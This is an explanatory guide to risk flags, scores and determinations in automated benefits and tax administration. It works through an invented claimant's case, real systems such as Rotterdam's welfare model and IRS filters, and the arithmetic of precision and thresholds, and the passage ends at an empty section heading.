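# Risk flags and decisions in automated public services

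## Flags, scores and decisions: the basic terms

A risk flag is a mark that a public body places on a person, a claim or a payment because something about the case suggests a problem. Benefits agencies and tax authorities use flags to find payments that may be wrong. Electoral registrars, child protection services, border forces and police also use them for other purposes. A flag gives an official a reason to look into a case. Deciding that someone must repay money or has lost an entitlement is a separate act with its own requirements. Much of the harm in this field has come from agencies treating flags as decisions.

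Nora Pike, an invented claimant, receives a monthly benefit from an invented agency, the Westmere Benefits Office. The benefit is open only to people with savings of £16,000 or less, and Pike declared £3,000 on her claim form. Every quarter the banks send Westmere a list of benefit recipients whose accounts hold more than the limit, and in March her name is on it, with £19,400. Westmere's software compares the list with its own files, finds two different figures for Pike and marks her record. Neither database shows that £16,400 of the money belongs to her brother, who cannot manage his own affairs. She keeps it for him in an account in her name, and under Westmere's rules money held for somebody else does not count as savings.

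### From data to appeal

The case starts with a form that Pike filled in two years ago and a balance that her bank reported in March. Both are accurate. The software connects them by name, date of birth and account number. This is a *data match*, a link between records in two databases that the office takes to concern the same person. Britain's National Fraud Initiative compares records in bulk from about 1,100 public and private organisations, according to the Public Sector Fraud Authority's *National Fraud Initiative strategy* (2025). It finds, for instance, pensions still being paid to people who have died. The Cabinet Office's *National Fraud Initiative Privacy Notice* says that nobody may assume a match is due to fraud, error or any other cause until a person has investigated.

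A *risk indicator* is a fact or pattern associated with a problem. Westmere's indicator is a balance above £16,000, a figure taken from real practice. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) can require banks to report accounts that receive certain benefits and meet an indicator of this kind. DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026) uses £16,000 as its example because that is the upper savings limit for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit.

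Other agencies use a *risk score*, a number that ranks cases or estimates the chance of a stated outcome. The agency also sets a *threshold*, the score at which it starts flagging cases. *Stopping Payment Errors Before They Happen* (Beckerman-Hsu, Baier and Thorn, 2025), a guide with examples from the US food assistance programme SNAP, ties the threshold to the staff available. An agency with enough reviewers can look at every case that has at least a 50 per cent chance of a payment error, while an agency with fewer might start at 70 per cent. The first agency would then flag a household that scores 60 per cent, and the second would pass the same household.

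A *flag* is the mark put on a case when an indicator is present or a score passes the threshold. Selection for review is a separate step, because an office may have more flags than its reviewers can get through. A Westmere reviewer opens Pike's file in April and finds nothing in it about a brother. If a colleague had noted years ago that Pike looks after her brother's money, the review could have ended there, without a letter. Under the British code, DWP need not contact a claimant if information it already holds satisfies it that the payments are right. If it does make contact, it undertakes to tell the claimant what information led it to do so.

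Westmere writes to Pike to ask about the £19,400. While it waits for her answer, it could suspend her benefit. That would be an *interim measure*, an adverse step an agency takes before making a determination. It would also be an *adverse action*, the wider term for any step that leaves a person worse off, such as a refusal, a stopped payment, a debt, a penalty or an arrest. Under the code, DWP must consider all the relevant information it holds before it suspends a payment based on bank data. That might include the claimant's declared savings or a rule that disregards part of her money. Westmere decides to keep paying.

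The next step is *verification*, which means confirming the facts of a flagged case from evidence other than the flag. Pike sends two years of statements showing her brother's pension going into the account, along with the letter appointing her to manage his affairs. The reviewer checks the appointment with the body that made it. Asking the bank to confirm the balance would have verified very little, because nobody disputes it.

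The last step inside the office is the *determination*, a finding by an authorised body, based on evidence, that settles a person's entitlement, liability or status. An officer finds that Pike's own savings are £3,000 and that her entitlement stands. If the officer had found against her, she could have appealed to a tribunal, which would have considered whose money it was, with little regard to whether the software had been right to mark her record.

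### What separates a flag from a determination

A flag means that a case resembles earlier cases that had a problem, or that two records conflict, whereas a determination means that the person's facts meet a legal test. Westmere's flag correctly identified an account in Pike's name that held more than £16,000. But the test in Westmere's rules concerns money that belongs to her, and cleaner bank data or better matching software would not have shown whether this money did.

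A determination must also meet requirements that a flag does not. The law must give someone the authority to make it, and that person needs evidence about the individual case. The claimant is entitled to reasons and a way to challenge the result. An agency cannot avoid these requirements by calling a determination a flag, and courts have their own tests for when a flag has in effect become the decision.

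A flag also does not always mean a loss for the claimant. The SNAP tools that Beckerman-Hsu and colleagues describe look for underpayments as well as overpayments, so a correct flag can raise a household's benefit. Many checks also find nothing to correct. DWP's Targeted Case Review programme examines Universal Credit claims that DWP considers at risk of being incorrect. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), only 20 per cent of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect. Some of those claimants had made honest mistakes.

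### Where flags come from

Most flags have one of four sources. An official can write a fixed rule, which may be a simple checklist, such as one that flags any household with four or more members and several sources of income. A data match can find conflicting records. A neighbour, former partner or employer can send a tip-off. Or a statistical model can estimate risk from features that past problem cases shared.

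Of these, only the statistical model involves machine learning, in which software derives a pattern from past cases instead of following a written rule. DWP has used one such model since May 2022 on requests for Universal Credit advances, repayable sums that people can request while they wait for their first regular payment. The department's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a "supervised machine learning classifier", which is software trained on past examples with known outcomes to sort new ones. The model assesses each request before any money goes out. An employee then reviews the requests it rates as high risk and approves or declines them. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that employees rejected about 7,000 of these high-risk requests over three years.

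Agencies can also combine these sources. Westmere applied a fixed rule to the banks' data and then matched the result against its own files, without any machine learning. An agency can add a score to a match, as the National Fraud Initiative does.

Public statements about "AI" in benefits are therefore easy to misread unless one checks which stage they cover. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer from October, DWP states that it does not use AI or machine learning models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The advances model was already in use by then, but this is consistent with the answer because the model sends requests to a caseworker for review, which is an earlier and milder step than a fraud investigation. The following month, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported a trial of a model that picks claims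 for review, with staff making all the decisions. This is also consistent with the answer to Parliament, although a claimant who gets a review letter may not experience it as different from an investigation.

### Why agencies check selectively

The most obvious reason to flag cases is that an agency cannot review them all, so it wants the ones it does review to contain more errors than a random sample would. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays more than 23 million people, and the National Audit Office reports that it overpaid an estimated £9.5 billion in 2024–25. Reviewing 1.15 million Universal Credit claims took DWP from August 2022 to March 2025, with a workforce that grew to about 3,100 of its own staff and about 2,600 agents from a contractor. DWP found its advances model about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a randomly chosen control group.

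Checking everyone would also burden the people checked, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Trendall notes that DWP once required every applicant for an advance to attend a face-to-face meeting. It paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, so the old rule would now mean at least that many meetings a year, for people who are asking for money because they cannot wait. Checks also take time away from other claims. Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Spectrum of AI Integration* that US states paid 97 per cent of unemployment claims on time before the pandemic and fewer than 60 per cent when applications surged. Checking every claim would make such delays longer for everyone waiting.

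Research on how claimants experience reviews is newer. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) report the first empirical study of Targeted Case Reviews, based on interviews with 22 claimants who had been through one. They expect the programme to reach millions of people in the coming years. Selective checking spares most claimants a review at any given time, which is a good argument for it if the selection is done well.

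Selection can go wrong in two ways. A *false positive* is a flagged case in which the suspected problem is absent, such as Pike's. A *false negative* is an unflagged case in which the problem is present. For example, another Westmere claimant might keep £30,000 in a foreign bank that does not send the office a list. The office would not flag the case, and the payments would continue. The British scheme has the same gap because DWP's power does not cover accounts outside the United Kingdom. An office that counts only the problems it finds among flagged cases will miss this claimant.

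### One flag, two uses

How much a false positive harms the person depends on what the agency does with the flag. In the story so far, Westmere used it to order a work queue. Pike's file moved ahead of files with no flag, a reviewer spent some hours on it, and her benefit arrived every month. Queue-ordering is common. In a 2022 survey of National Fraud Initiative users, 65 per cent told the Public Sector Fraud Authority that they regularly used its risk scores to prioritise their work. Beckerman-Hsu and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for SNAP. A caseworker decides the claim in the ordinary way, and if the tool flags it, a supervisor rereads the file before the benefit goes out. A household whose amount was right loses nothing and may never learn of the flag, while the agency spends staff time on the extra review.

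Suppose that Westmere had set its software to stop payment on the night the banks' list arrived. The data, the indicator and the flag would be the same, but Pike would find out when her rent failed to go through, and she would have to prove whose money it was while she had no income. She might well win in the end, but she would have lost her income before anyone had looked at her case.

Martin and colleagues rank uses of AI in benefits work by their probable influence on the outcome. Reading scanned text is near the low end, and grouping cases to decide the order of work is higher. Marking claims as suspected fraud without further investigation is close to the high end, which is fully automated decision-making. They put a Michigan system, which falsely accused thousands of unemployment claimants of fraud, at the high end. People lost their benefits, and some reported fines as high as $100,000.

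They conclude that safeguards should grow with a tool's influence, and that heavy procedure for every minor use of software would also do harm. They have a point. Nearly half of SNAP denials in 2022 involved an incorrect decision by a human official or a failure to give proper notice, so keeping software out of the process does not guarantee correct decisions or proper notice. But they sort tools by function, and the same function can have mild effects on people in one office and harsh effects in another.

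Many real uses of flags fall between silently reordering files and stopping a payment. If a SNAP office gives flagged households a longer interview or asks them for more documents, the flag affects households whose benefits were correct, as Beckerman-Hsu and colleagues acknowledge. Even at Westmere, which never missed a payment, Pike had to find two years of bank statements.

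## Writing down what a flag claims

If the reviewer who opened Nora Pike's file in April had found only the words "high fraud risk", the reviewer would not have known what Pike may have done, when, or which record suggested it. Nor could anyone have shown the label to be wrong, because even if the reviewer had established that Pike's own savings were £3,000, a colleague could still have maintained that she was a high risk who happened to be in order this time.

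An agency can prevent this by writing down what each flag means, in one sentence that somebody could check, before it starts using the flag. The sentence has to name the outcome, the population, the period, the record that measures the outcome and the threshold. Westmere's could read:

> The flag marks anyone receiving this benefit who declared savings of £16,000 or less on the claim form, but for whom the banks' March list shows more than £16,000 in accounts in their name.

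Anyone with access to the list and the form can check this claim, and in Pike's case it is true. The claim leaves out fraud because neither record contains anything about intent. Writing it out also shows that the flag will catch people whose declarations were correct when they made them, since a form can be two years old, as Pike's is. Without the word "March" in the claim, the flag could stay on a file for years after the balance had fallen.

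### Fraud, error or any overpayment

The outcome is the part agencies most often get wrong, usually by writing "fraud" when they mean something wider. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* divides overpayments into fraud, claimant error and official error, which includes the department's own processing mistakes and delays. A tool that predicts overpayments of any kind will therefore flag some people whom the department overpaid through its own error. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026), the fraud category covers claimants who gave wrong or incomplete information, or failed to report a change, and are suspected of fraudulent intent. A case can therefore count as fraud in the national figures without a court having considered it.

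Commercial tools can be even looser. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, obtained documents about FraudCaster, a product that scores benefit recipients on their supposed likelihood of committing fraud. Its food assistance alerts are triggered when recipients travel 25 miles or more to shop, or when households share an internet address. A family that lives far from a supermarket would set off the first alert, and neighbours who share a connection would set off the second. A checkable statement would give the distance or the shared address and leave the reviewer to find the reason.

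Beckerman-Hsu and colleagues note that a tool can estimate the dollar amount of a payment error instead of giving a yes or no. But larger households can receive more in food assistance, so a tool that looks for the largest errors would probably send more families with children to review.

### Ranks and probabilities

A score of 0.60 can be an estimated chance or just a position in a queue. Reading it as a chance requires knowing that the scores are *calibrated*, which means that among cases with the same score, the share that have the outcome matches the score. Suppose Westmere buys a model that scores 200 claims at 0.30 and another 200 at 0.60. If the scores are calibrated, about 60 claims in the first group and 120 in the second involve an overpayment. Westmere checks all 400 and finds overpayments in 20 of the first group and 40 of the second. The model is still useful for ordering work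 because it gave the riskier group the higher score. But an officer who reads 0.60 as "more likely than not" will be wrong about four out of five claims in the second group.

An agency that flags cases by rank, such as the top tenth of its caseload, will flag the same share every year, even a year in which hardly anyone was overpaid.

Verbal categories hide the difference between a score and a probability. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) sets out the formula behind a risk profile for student grants. The profile adds points based on age and distance from the parents' home, then multiplies them by a factor for the type of education. A total of 60 to 79 is "high risk" and 80 to 180 is "very high risk". A student with 70 points before the multiplication is "high risk" in higher professional education, where the factor is 1.0, but "very high risk" in the lowest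 vocational tier, where a factor of 1.2 raises the total to 84. The formula does not convert these totals into probabilities.

### Facts about the person, and missing facts

The Dutch score also isn't based on anything the student did wrong. Two students of the same age, on the same type of course and at the same distance from their parents get the same score, even if only one of them is entitled to the grant. The score describes people like the student. Westmere's flag, by contrast, concerns an account in Pike's own name, which a reviewer can ask about. A resemblance gives the reviewer no particular fact to ask about, so the reviewer has to start the inquiry from nothing. The flag statement should make clear whether it claims a fact about the person or a resemblance to other people.

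A flag's written claim should also separate a recorded event from a missing record. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) checks whether people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a credit for workers on low to moderate incomes, are entitled to claim the children on their returns. It uses data that should contain the parents' Social Security numbers. In TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the inspector general for US tax administration, the IRS acknowledges that these numbers are missing more often for Black and Hispanic fathers, and that the gaps have probably raised the relative audit rate for Black taxpayers. In those cases, it was true that no record linked the child to the taxpayer, but this was partly because the database was incomplete. SAVE, the US citizenship-checking tool, has the same problem.

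### What a label records

A statistical model learns from past cases, and the outcome recorded for each case is its *label*. In this field, the label nearly always records something an official did. *Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models* (2020) describes a welfare model in which a person's label is 1 if the authority sent them a claim to repay unlawful benefit, and 0 otherwise. The paper acknowledges that the zeros include people who broke the rules without anyone noticing. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it makes models hard to test as well as to train.

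Timing can spoil a label too. Once an authority finds against someone, it stops the benefit and the person's income changes. A model given the later income could "predict" the finding from its consequences. The paper therefore takes all its inputs from before January 2015 and its labels from afterwards.

Some labels record only that a person did not answer a letter. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the US Congress's auditor, found that the IRS counted an audit as a "change" when the taxpayer did not reply or sent too little information. The division that runs these audits uses past results to plan new ones, so it could end up selecting the kinds of people who do not reply. GAO recommended also calculating the results without these cases, and the IRS agreed.

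A sanctions list records formal action by an authority, but that action may be for something other than billing abuse. In *Explainable Provider Behavior Profiles for Fraud, Waste, and Abuse Review*, Park and Brociner (2026) describe a system that ranks US health-care providers for review by changes in their billing, and compare its rankings with later entries on two sanctions lists. One list contains providers whose billing rights were revoked by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Of the 83 revocations in the comparison, 27 were for failing to meet standards or enrolment rules, 17 concerned site visits or reporting duties, and only two were for billing abuse or false information.

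Park and Brociner found that reviewing the 250 top-ranked providers in each quarter, 1,000 reviews in total, would have found six later revocations, about 218 times as many as random selection. Five of the six belonged to the site-visit and reporting group, which affects how that figure should be read. Being on the list shows that an authority took a particular action on a particular date for a stated reason. Park and Brociner conclude that being listed does not by itself establish fraud and that being absent does not clear a provider. They kept the lists out of the system's design and used them only for the later comparison, which seems the right use for such a label.

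### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it ranked them with a machine learning model, first built with the consulting firm Accenture, and on average investigated the 1,000 or so with the highest scores. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how reporters obtained the model, its code and, through a mistake by the city, the training data without names. Outsiders have examined very few other systems of this kind so thoroughly.

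The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and the length of the person's last relationship. According to WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), 54 of the inputs were caseworkers' subjective assessments. One field recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so the comment "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect on the score as a comment saying the opposite. The software passed each person through 500 decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions, and combined the results into a score between 0 and 1.

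The training data covered 12,707 people Rotterdam had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The "yes fraud" label included honest mistakes. The city itself attributes many violations to the requirement that recipients report small changes immediately, through a process many of them do not understand. It had selected people for investigation through random checks, anonymous tips and themed investigations, such as checks on all the men in one postcode. If tips had mostly concerned women and had uncovered more violations than random checks, the model would have associated being a woman with fraud. The data also included only 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample, yet age influenced the score more than any other input.

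To isolate the effect of a characteristic, the reporters copied the data, changed that characteristic for everyone and ran the model again. People passed the high-risk threshold about 2.2 times as often when their Dutch was set to poor as when it was set to good. The model produced more than five times as many flags when everyone was a migrant mother as when everyone was a single Dutch man.

These tests show how the model treated different groups, but they cannot show whether those groups broke the rules more often, because the city withheld the labels. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings of bias and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. The evidence on accuracy is less clear. The city's evaluation found the model 50 per cent better than random selection, while an outside expert who saw its performance curve called it "essentially random guessing". A 50 per cent improvement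 might be enough to justify using the model to select people for a light check. But some of Rotterdam's investigations involved home visits in which officials reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes, and Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* found that hundreds of people with high scores had lost their benefits since 2018.

Nor could anyone read the score as a chance of fraud. About half of the people in the training data had a recorded violation, compared with about 21 per cent in a random sample of recipients. If that had been the only difference between the two groups, and the scores had been calibrated on the training data, a correction would be simple:

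real odds = score ÷ (1 − score) × 0.21 ÷ 0.79

A score of 0.70 gives corrected odds of 2.33 × 0.27, or about 0.62, which is a 38 per cent chance. The correction leaves everyone's rank unchanged, but it changes the conclusion from "probably broke the rules" to "probably did not". Rotterdam could fairly have said that a flagged recipient's recorded characteristics resembled those of people whom earlier investigators had found to have broken the rules, deliberately or not, more closely than did those of nine-tenths of the caseload.

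Amsterdam later took much more care over fairness but still had trouble with its label. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that predicted whether an application was "investigation worthy", a label the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases had that label, although staff normally flagged about 7 per cent of recipients. In a 2023 pilot, the model flagged too many people. A higher threshold would have flagged fewer, but the model would still have been predicting caseworkers' opinions.

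### Changing what a model predicts

An agency with good labels can still change who gets flagged by choosing a different outcome. The best evidence comes from *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (*The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025). Elzayn, Smith and colleagues studied about 148 million US tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for 2014. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, although its selection process did not use race. Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC).

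To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used returns that the IRS had picked at random and examined almost line by line, so the outcomes were not limited to people who had looked suspicious. They trained two models of the same type on these returns. One predicted how much a person had overclaimed in credits, and the other predicted the total tax they had underreported for any reason. Each model then selected 1.45 per cent of EITC claimants, the actual audit rate. The figures are from the July 2024 version of the study.

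| How claimants are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreporting among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

Changing the predicted quantity reversed the disparity. Credits depend heavily on children, and mistakes about which children a person may claim were more common on Black taxpayers' returns. One likely reason is that the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support the child. The largest sums came from business owners who hid so much income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and these owners were disproportionately not Black.

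The IRS had a practical reason to look for overclaimed credits, since auditing a return with substantial business income cost about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the extra tax detected would far exceed the extra cost, though the IRS might have to do fewer audits at first. The choice of outcome explains only part of the disparity. A perfect ranking by actual overclaimed credits would have produced a little over half of it, so prediction errors probably contributed too.

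The IRS has since acknowledged the disparity, and it started 53 per cent fewer EITC audits in fiscal year 2024 than the year before. As of May 2025, it had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. TIGTA describes two new pilot models, one aimed at eligibility for credits and the other at business expenses. Neither model predicts fraud, since people can underreport tax by accident, and the IRS should label each flag with the quantity the model predicts.

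### A template for a flag statement

An agency can fill in the following for each flag and show it to the reviewer next to the case:

> Among [population], this flag marks cases in which [record] shows or predicts [outcome] during [period], above [threshold]. It is based on [a fact about this person / a missing record / a resemblance to past cases with the label ...]. [If there is a score and someone has checked it:] When [who] checked [which sample] on [date], [share] of cases with this score had the outcome. [If there is a score but nobody has checked it:] The score is only a rank. The flag does not show [the parts of the legal test that remain open], [intent] or [other explanations that the record cannot rule out]. The absence of a flag does not show [what the record leaves out].

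For Pike's flag, the last part would read:

The flag does not show who owns the money, whether it is still in the account or whether the claimant meant to mislead the office. A claimant who is not flagged may still have savings over the limit, because the list leaves out foreign banks.

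## Counting the errors a flag can make

Once an office has written down which problem a flag should find, it can count how often its reviewers find that problem. Nora Pike's case would count here as a false positive. The office also has to include claims without a flag in the count, because some of those are wrong too.

Suppose Westmere pays 100,000 claims and 2 per cent of them are wrong. Its flag marks 80 per cent of the wrong claims and mistakenly marks 5 per cent of the right ones.

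| | Claim is wrong | Claim is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The *base rate*, the share of all claims that are wrong, is 2 per cent. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong claims that the flag marks, here 80 per cent. The *false-positive rate* is the share of right claims that it marks, here 5 per cent. Together they determine *precision*, the share of flagged claims that are wrong:

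precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

For Westmere that is 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.049), or about 25 per cent. About three in four flagged claimants have nothing wrong with their claims, even though the flag leaves 95 per cent of right claims unmarked, because right claims are so common that 5 per cent of them outnumber 80 per cent of the wrong ones. The seller could truthfully call the flag 95 per cent accurate, since it sorts 94,700 of the 100,000 claims correctly, but a flag that never marked anyone would be 98 per cent accurate.

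Precision also depends on what share of the claims an office screens are wrong. The same flag would have a precision of 64 per cent if 10 per cent of claims were wrong, but only about 7 per cent if 0.5 per cent were wrong. The same tool can therefore do well on claims already under suspicion and badly on an ordinary caseload.

### Moving the threshold

Westmere could raise its threshold so that the flag marks only half of the wrong claims but just 1 per cent of the right ones.

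| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| Right claims flagged | 4,900 | 980 |
| Wrong claims missed | 400 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 25% | 51% |
| Share of unflagged claims that are wrong | 0.4% | 1.0% |

The lower threshold flags 4,520 more claims than the higher one, and 600 of these are wrong, about one for every seven or eight extra reviews. An office choosing between the two should look at that rate rather than the overall precision of 25 per cent, which makes the extra reviews look more productive than they are.

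The lower threshold suits a check that claimants never notice, such as a second reading of the file. The higher one suits a letter asking for two years of bank statements, which at the lower threshold would go to 4,900 people whose claims are correct. Westmere could also use both, rereading all 6,500 files and writing only to people who score above the higher threshold or whose files still raise a real question after the second reading.

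Neither threshold would justify stopping payments automatically. Even at the higher one, almost half of the households that lost their income would have done nothing wrong. To reach a precision of 95 per cent while catching half of the incorrect claims, Westmere could flag only about 53 of the 98,000 correct claims.

### What real systems have achieved

Published error counts are scarce. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that researchers have carried out comparatively few independent evaluations of systems in use in employment and welfare. Forecasts are easier to find. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews in US food assistance, assumes that AI would flag 80 per cent of detectable errors and that 80 per cent of its flags would be correct. It also assumes that reviewers would correct 80 per cent of the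 real errors they reviewed, so even if they reviewed every flag, they would fix only 64 per cent of the detectable errors. Each flag would point to a particular item in a file, such as earned income, which may be easier to get right than a judgement about a whole claim.

A British model that DWP used to select Housing Benefit claims for review was much less accurate in use than in its pilot. Housing Benefit helps people on low incomes pay their rent. In the pilot, two out of three high-risk cases that staff reviewed involved a wrong payment. After three years of use, the figure was one in three, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), which draws on data that the privacy group obtained from DWP. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) puts the number of people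 wrongly investigated at more than 200,000, which implies roughly 300,000 reviews. DWP spent about £4.4 million on the checks that found nothing, or about £22 a check, not counting the claimants' time and worry.

Both fractions count wrong payments among reviewed claims. Big Brother Watch says the model "seriously underperforms", which is fair when it is compared with the pilot. Whether it beat random selection depends on what share of all Housing Benefit claims were wrong. One in three would be a good result if that share were 5 per cent, but a poor one if it were 30 per cent.

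The odds that a reviewed claim was wrong fell fourfold, from 2:1 to 1:2. With the same detection and false-positive rates, a lower base rate alone would explain this drop only if the odds of an error across the whole caseload had also fallen fourfold. It seems more likely that the pilot cases differed from the later ones, or that the model worked less well in regular use.

### The US tax refund filters

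The IRS holds back a refund when one of its filters flags the return as possibly filed using another person's identity. The *false detection rate* of these filters is the share of flagged returns that turn out to be legitimate. According to TIGTA's *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (2026), the rate averaged 59 per cent from 2018 to 2022 and was 55 per cent in 2023 and 52 per cent in 2024.

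TIGTA also gives the errors as a share of all returns. The filters caught 2.4 million legitimate returns in 2024, or 1.4 per cent of the 163.5 million filed. Both percentages describe the same mistakes, and the smaller one helps in judging how many taxpayers the filters affect, but an official deciding what to do with a flagged return needs the larger one.

The other 48 per cent of flagged returns were not necessarily fraudulent. By late December 2024, the IRS had confirmed identity theft in 185,000 of the 4.4 million returns selected that year, or about 4 per cent. Many of the remaining cases were unresolved, and a taxpayer's failure to reply does not prove fraud. *Review of the 2025 Filing Season* (2025), by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, cites the office's earlier research showing that some legitimate taxpayers missed out on a 2020 refund because they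 did not answer the letter asking them to verify their identity. The precision of the filters in 2024 was therefore somewhere between about 4 and 48 per cent.

The newest figures, for the 2026 filing season, have the same gap. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026) says the IRS had flagged 2.6 million returns for identity theft by 18 April. It had released refunds on about 1.2 million of these returns, or 44 per cent, and confirmed 59,000 thefts. More than half of the cases were still open, so the 44 per cent is not a final false detection rate.

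Separate filters look for other kinds of refund fraud, such as invented wages. They flagged about 218,000 returns by 15 April. The IRS had verified 28 per cent of these for release, down from 42 per cent a year earlier. The drop could mean that the filters had improved, or that the IRS was verifying returns more slowly because it had lost 27 per cent of its workforce since before the 2025 season.

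In 2024 the IRS extended some of its identity theft filters to a type of return they had previously excluded, which had much the same effect as lowering a threshold. Selections of these returns rose from 78,000 to 263,000, and the share that were legitimate rose from 22 to 50 per cent. The filters therefore caught about 131,000 legitimate returns, up from about 17,000. Roughly 62 per cent of the 185,000 additional selections were legitimate, which is worse than the 50 per cent average suggests.

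### Why flags go wrong

Six causes account for most false flags, and each needs a different remedy, so an office can't work out what to repair from a count of false flags alone.

The first error is a match to the *wrong person*. An identity thief files a return under somebody else's Social Security number, and the IRS then rejects the real owner's return. The number is correct on both returns, but it does not show who sent the first one. The remedy is to verify identity with something the thief is unlikely to have.

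A *stale record* was once true but is now out of date. The Taxpayer Advocate Service gives the example of a newly married woman who signs her tax return with her spouse's surname. Her name no longer matches the government's record, so the IRS cannot post the return to her account until somebody resolves the mismatch. Updating the name on record would help her, but better modelling would not.

A *missing record* is an event that happened but does not appear in the database. In the 2024 filing season, 20 million returns reported income from pensions and similar sources. For 15 million of them, the IRS did not yet have the payer's form, because payers have until 31 March to send it and the season opens in January. TIGTA is mainly concerned about the fraud this allows. But a filter that treated the missing form as a sign of invented income would also hold up refunds for honest pensioners. British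 families lost Child Benefit through a similar inference, when travel records showed them leaving the country but not coming back.

An office can also draw a *wrong inference from true data*. Michigan's unemployment fraud system, MiDAS, accused more than 40,000 people over two years and demanded repayment with penalties of 400 per cent. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) reports that a later audit found 93 per cent of the accusations were wrong. MiDAS did not distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes, so it could accuse claimants of dishonesty over real discrepancies in their paperwork. It also had incomplete data and made inaccurate calculations, and correcting one of these faults would not have fixed the others.

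A *model error* is a fault in the filter or score itself. Between the 2024 and 2025 filing seasons, returns flagged for identity theft fell from 3.4 million to 2.3 million. The Taxpayer Advocate Service attributes this partly to the correction of several filter errors, one of which had misclassified returns claiming the Fuel Tax Credit. The IRS had good reason to watch that credit, since it had warned taxpayers about scams involving it, but the filter was still faulty.

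The last cause is a *legal rule mistranslated into code*. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for instance, averaged people's annual income across the year, although the benefit rules depended on what they had earned each fortnight. In *How Do Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?* (2025), Gules-Guctas analyses 71 US federal and state court dockets from challenges to algorithm-based decisions on disability, unemployment and food benefits. She finds that results departed from the law when flawed data, poor design choices or system limits compromised the translation of legal requirements into code. She sees this as a governance problem that later technical fixes alone cannot solve.

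The dockets cover only people who went to court, so they are more useful for showing how such errors arise than how often they happen. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), a legal study of automated benefits, reports that the wrong rules usually got into the software through mistake or inattention. Even an unintended change can affect every claimant in the same position.

A mistranslated rule is also hard to find by checking results against past decisions. If the same code produced those decisions, the flag will match them perfectly. Someone has to compare the code with the law, which requires access to the code. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a study of rights to evidence about algorithms, lists Medicaid litigation in Idaho and a case over Arkansas's ARChoices programme among the challenges that succeeded with full access. In an Indiana welfare case, the challengers had no access and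 failed.

### Two flags from one source

A reviewer who sees two flags on a file will naturally take the case more seriously. Whether that is justified depends on whether the flags can be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose that Westmere adds a second flag with the same error rates as the first has at the lower threshold. If the two flags' mistakes are independent, a right claim with one false flag is no more likely than any other right claim to get the second. The second flag would mark 1,280 of the 1,600 wrong claims and 245 of the 4,900 right claims that the first had flagged. About 84 per cent of claims with both flags would be wrong, compared with 25 per cent of flagged claims with only the first flag in use.

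Now suppose that the second flag uses the same bank list under a different name, "undeclared assets". It would mark the same 6,500 claims, and precision would still be 25 per cent. Most real pairs of flags fall between these extremes. If the second flag marked 90 per cent of the wrong claims that had the first flag and 60 per cent of the right ones, precision would rise only to 33 per cent.

Records in two databases can come from the same source. If the tax office told Westmere about the interest on Pike's account, this would support the bank's figure but give no reason to think the money was hers. If a colleague had put a "suspected fraud" marker on her file because of the March list, that marker would be a third flag with the same origin. The letter appointing Pike to manage her brother's affairs is different, because it comes from another body and concerns the fact in dispute.

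Missed errors can be connected in the same way. The food assistance simulation assumes that each detectable error triggers a flag independently of the others. But if a tool misreads a payslip that affects two parts of a claim, it may well miss errors in both.

### Unequal errors between groups

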